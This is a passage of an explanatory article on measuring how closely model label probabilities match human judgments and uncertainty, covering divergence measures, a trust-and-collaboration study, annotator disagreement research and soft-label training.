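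The Jensen–Shannon distance treats the two sides equally by comparing each with their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

Jensen–Shannon distance = √(½ × D(P‖M) + ½ × D(Q‖M))

It is always finite, while the other two become infinite if one distribution assigns zero probability to a label that has a nonzero probability in the other. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 to about 0.83.

The first row below compares model A (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) with a hypothetical reader of the headphones pair who has the same view as model B (0.35, 0.60, 0.05). The other rows reverse the roles and add a confident disagreement.

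| Person | Model | Forward | Inverse | Jensen–Shannon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure, leans neutral | Sure of neutral | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Sure of neutral | Unsure, leans neutral | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Sure of neutral | Sure of entailment (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | 3.18 | 3.18 | 0.74 |

The forward divergence is high when the model is more certain than the person, and the inverse divergence is high when the model is less certain. The Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't distinguish between these two cases. All three measures are much higher when there is a confident disagreement about the label, so an average over many questions can depend mainly on how often the person and the model chose different labels.

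### What participants said about their closest model

For each of the 50 questions, Kural and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the option a participant had picked and each model's distribution. They matched each participant with the model that had the smallest total distance. They told participants that this model was their "most similar agent" and asked them to review where they and the model had agreed or disagreed, and which of them had been right.

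Participants then rated whether they would collaborate with the model on the task, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". They also rated how much they trusted it "to make rational decisions", from 1 to 5. The researchers call this second rating cognitive trust, meaning trust based on how well someone reasons rather than on liking them.

| Matched model | People | Forward | Inverse | Jensen–Shannon | Collaboration | Trust |
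| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 60 | 0.53 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 3.9 | 3.36 |
| LSTM | 34 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 3.7 | 3.41 |
| Davinci | 6 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 4.1 | 2.66 |

Across all 100 people, collaboration averaged 3.88 and trust 3.34. Kural and colleagues conclude that people tend to collaborate with the models most similar to them but don't necessarily trust those models as much.

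The study can't support the first half of that conclusion, because nobody rated a model that was unlike them. Participants might have been just as willing to work with their second-closest model, or with any model that seemed competent. The differences between the groups even suggest the opposite, since Davinci's group was the furthest from its model by Jensen–Shannon distance and the most willing to collaborate, while the LSTM's group was the closest and the least willing.

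The gap between the two ratings is also hard to interpret. The questions used different scales, and participants who answered "probably yes" to collaboration did not have to follow through. A person might reasonably agree to work with a model she only partly trusts if she can check its answers.

### Does shared confidence explain the ratings?

Kural and colleagues suggest that people want to collaborate with a model when both are confident of the same answer, which lowers the inverse divergence. They also suggest that people lose trust in a model that is confident when they are unsure, which raises the forward divergence. Davinci fits both ideas. It has the lowest inverse divergence and the highest collaboration rating, as well as the highest forward divergence and the lowest trust rating.

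But only six people rated Davinci. Their collaboration ratings must have added up to 25, since no other total gives an average close to 4.1. If two people had chosen one point lower, the average would have been 3.83, below RoBERTa's. The trust gap is larger, at about 0.7 points, but if trust ratings typically vary by about one point, an average of six has a standard error of 0.4, so this gap could also be chance.

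The other two models, RoBERTa and the LSTM, don't fit the explanation well. Their almost identical inverse divergences can't explain why RoBERTa got the higher collaboration rating. The LSTM's group also picked its model's exact distribution more often than RoBERTa's group did, yet was less willing to collaborate. On trust, the LSTM scored 0.05 higher than RoBERTa despite its higher forward divergence. That difference is too small to mean much, so in practice only the Davinci result supports the idea that overconfidence harms trust.

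Kural and colleagues note that the Jensen–Shannon distance correctly orders the three models by trust. A measure unrelated to trust would do so one time in six. The study had three measures and two ratings, so there were six possible comparisons, and chance would produce about one perfect match.

A simpler explanation for the low trust in Davinci is that it was right far less often than the other two models, and participants had just reviewed its mistakes. RoBERTa and the LSTM were equally accurate, and participants trusted them almost equally. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of overconfidence, researchers would need to show people two models that give the same answers with different confidence, then ask how much they trust each one.

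Individual ratings of collaboration and trust had a correlation of 0.3 (p = 0.002) after the researchers excluded two outliers. With 98 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.47. Kural and colleagues take the weak correlation as a sign that people may not need to trust a model to collaborate with it. But a single answer on a five-point scale measures an attitude only roughly, which makes correlations look weaker than they are.

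### The average person is further from a model than the crowd is

Most research on label distributions pools many people's votes, which can make a model look much closer to individual people than it is. Suppose 60 people are certain of neutral, 40 are certain of entailment, and a model assigns 0.60 to neutral and 0.40 to entailment. The model matches the pooled votes, so the forward divergence is zero. But when the divergence is measured for each person separately, it averages 0.67, because each person is certain of one label while the model splits its probability between two.

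Kural and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their 100 participants with the models in both ways:

| Model | Inverse divergence, average person | Inverse divergence, pooled votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| LSTM | 1.48 | 0.64 |
| Davinci | 1.33 | 1.06 |

Davinci was closer than the LSTM to the average person but further from the pooled votes. Pooled votes therefore aren't a reliable way to predict whether a particular user will feel understood by a model.

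### People prefer advisers that make familiar mistakes

Psychologists have long found that people are drawn to others who resemble them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reviews signs that people respond to machines the same way, including a study in which people trusted an AI agent more when its values were similar to their own.

The best controlled test examined similarity in mistakes rather than in uncertainty. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) first asked 305 people to judge 50 cases in one of three tasks: whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. They then built decision aids that were equally accurate but wrong on different cases. One kind was wrong where most people are wrong, another where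 most people are right, and a third at random.

Another 596 people each used one aid. They answered 25 questions with feedback and 25 without, giving an answer before and after seeing the advice.

| | Fails where people fail | Fails where people succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer disagreed with the aid | 26% | 57% |
| Switched to the aid's answer after disagreeing | 43% | 26% |
| Switched, as a share of all questions | 11% | 15% |

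People rated the aid with human-like mistakes as more useful, more predictable and about 6 percentage points more accurate, although it was no more accurate. They were also more willing to give way when it disagreed with them, whether it was right or wrong, so the resemblance didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy improved slightly more with the aid that made unfamiliar mistakes, because it could correct their mistakes more often.

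Much of the difference in ratings came from people's dislike of strange mistakes. They rated the human-like aid only slightly more useful than the random one, which could be due to chance, but rated the aid that failed on easy cases clearly less useful than both. An AI may therefore lose more trust from one absurd error than it gains from making the same mistakes as people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' aids gave answers without probabilities, so the results don't show whether people value shared uncertainty in the same way.

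Working with an AI can also create resemblance, because people's confidence tends to move towards the AI's. In *As Confidence Aligns*, people's confidence shifted this way even though they became no more accurate, and the shift was weaker when they received feedback on their answers. Kural and colleagues' participants saw the models' percentages before recording their own confidence, so some of their resemblance to a model may have come from seeing its numbers.

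### Why disagreement between people can be information

Researchers long treated disagreement between annotators as noise. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces this approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which jointly estimates each item's true label and each annotator's reliability. The method assumes that a true label exists and that anyone who chose a different one made an error. Researchers who study human label variation question that assumption.

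In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether people's disagreement about what a sentence implies is only noise, using about 500 sentence pairs from five collections. For each pair, 50 people used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was given the first, from definitely false to definitely true. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings should form a single hump around the true answer. If people understood the sentences differently, there might be two or more humps. The researchers set aside ten ratings for each pair, fitted both kinds of curve to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten.

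A curve with one hump was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs. But where a curve with several humps gave different predictions, it nearly always did better on new ratings, so the separate camps reappeared there. Disagreement also persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or gave people more context.

A year later, Nie and colleagues published ChaosNLI, which includes 100 new labels for each of 1,514 pairs from the Stanford corpus. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the official label on 25% of these pairs. One premise described a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis was that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral.

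The researchers used questions with obvious answers to screen out careless workers, then had 100 new people label each of 200 Stanford pairs. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' label distributions was 0.06. The best model's distance from the human votes was 0.22, and that of a program that assigned each label a probability of one third was 0.38. A 50–50 split that reappears with new people reflects the sentences and how people read them, and a single label discards that information.

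Some disagreement between annotators is still error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the label an annotator believes is right, which can differ from person to person, from how consistently she expresses that belief. Votes alone mix the two, but asking people how sure they are can help separate them. Riedler and colleagues found that people who disagreed were often confident, which suggests that they had understood the pair differently rather than guessed.

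Missing information doesn't explain all of the disagreement either. Riedler and colleagues showed the same five people a caption and later the photograph it described. Disagreement rose on 85 of the 225 pairs and fell on 63, even though the photograph should have settled many questions that the caption left open.

### Training models on the full range of answers

Developers usually train a classifier on the majority label. For a pair on which people split 0.35, 0.60, 0.05, the training target is then 0, 1, 0, and the model earns the best score by being certain of neutral. Soft-label training uses the human distribution as the target instead:

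loss = −(sum over labels of human share × log of model's probability)

This loss is lowest when the model reproduces 0.35, 0.60, and 0.05 exactly. It equals the forward divergence plus a number that doesn't depend on the model, so training on it reduces the forward divergence.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two methods on ChaosNLI, politeness ratings, and photographs that people found hard to classify. They trained small classifiers on top of larger models that they left unchanged. The last column below is the correlation between how evenly the model spread its probabilities and how evenly people spread their votes.

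| Task | Training target | Accuracy | Forward divergence | Correlation with human disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChaosNLI | Majority label | 51.8% | 0.367 | 0.13 |
| ChaosNLI | Full distribution | 55.3% | 0.319 | 0.28 |
| Politeness | Majority label | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.23 |
| Politeness | Full distribution | 52.0% | 0.361 | 0.29 |
| Photographs | Majority label | 78.5% | 0.596 | 0.35 |
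| Photographs | Full distribution | 78.1% | 0.406 | 0.49 |

Soft-label training brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's in all three tasks without a significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues report an average fall in divergence of 32%, but that figure is for the photographs alone. Divergence fell by about 13% for ChaosNLI and about 16% for politeness, so the average is closer to 20%. Even after training, the models' uncertainty followed human disagreement only loosely.

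Collecting new votes can also correct wrong labels, which could make soft labels look more useful than they are. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues collected about six new annotations per image in a 2026 study of digits, then trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels, or the full distribution of annotations. The results below are for their most capable network on images that people disagreed about. An answer counts as right if it matches the new majority.

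| Training target | Handwritten digits: accuracy | Handwritten digits: forward divergence | Generated digits: accuracy | Generated digits: forward divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority label | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Full distribution | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

On the handwritten digits, the new majority labels did not improve accuracy, so the gain of about 3 points came from the soft labels. On the generated digits, relabelling and soft labels each added about 4 points. The probabilities improved more than the accuracy did. On the handwritten digits, the divergence fell by more than half when the network learned from the full distribution rather than the new majority. The choice of target made almost no difference on handwritten digits that everyone agreed about.

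A model produced the original labels for the generated digits, which were also probabilities. People's majority label differed from these labels on about a third of the images, so soft labels from another model are a poor substitute for human ones when the aim is to reflect human doubt. Both studies used small networks, and the gains could differ for large language models.

### Should a model copy human doubt when an answer exists?

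Singh and colleagues argue that when an item is truly ambiguous, the distribution of human answers is the ground truth. That is reasonable for the parachute pair, because no further fact would settle whether "falling to safety" fits the scene, and a 50–50 split from a model accurately describes how people read the sentence.

Other questions have an answer that people miss. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a language task on which typically only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on such questions and a model can get 95% of them right. If the model copied the human split, its confidence would be 35 percentage points too low, and users would have less reason to accept corrections they need.

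Human doubt can still be a useful warning when the evidence is poor. Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of someone told to write a 7 who produces a digit most people would read as a 1. The right answer is 7 because the writer intended it, but the image may not contain enough information for a person or a model to recover it. High confidence in either digit would be a mistake. When people hesitate over a long multiplication, however, the numbers fully determine the answer, so a model that can multiply need not be uncertain.

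Vote shares look the same in all these cases, so a developer can't decide from them alone which doubts a model should learn. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* points out that scoring a model on how closely it matches the distribution of human answers doesn't measure the quality of its decisions. A model could instead report its own confidence separately from how people would probably split, for example "I am 95% sure the answer is neutral, but about 40% of people would say entailment."

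Kural and colleagues hope to use their results to fine-tune models so that people collaborate with them or trust them more. If that means making models resemble people, it could backfire on questions that people get wrong. Their participants' most common answer was wrong on 8 of the 50 questions, and a model that had learned to copy those answers would have made the same mistakes.
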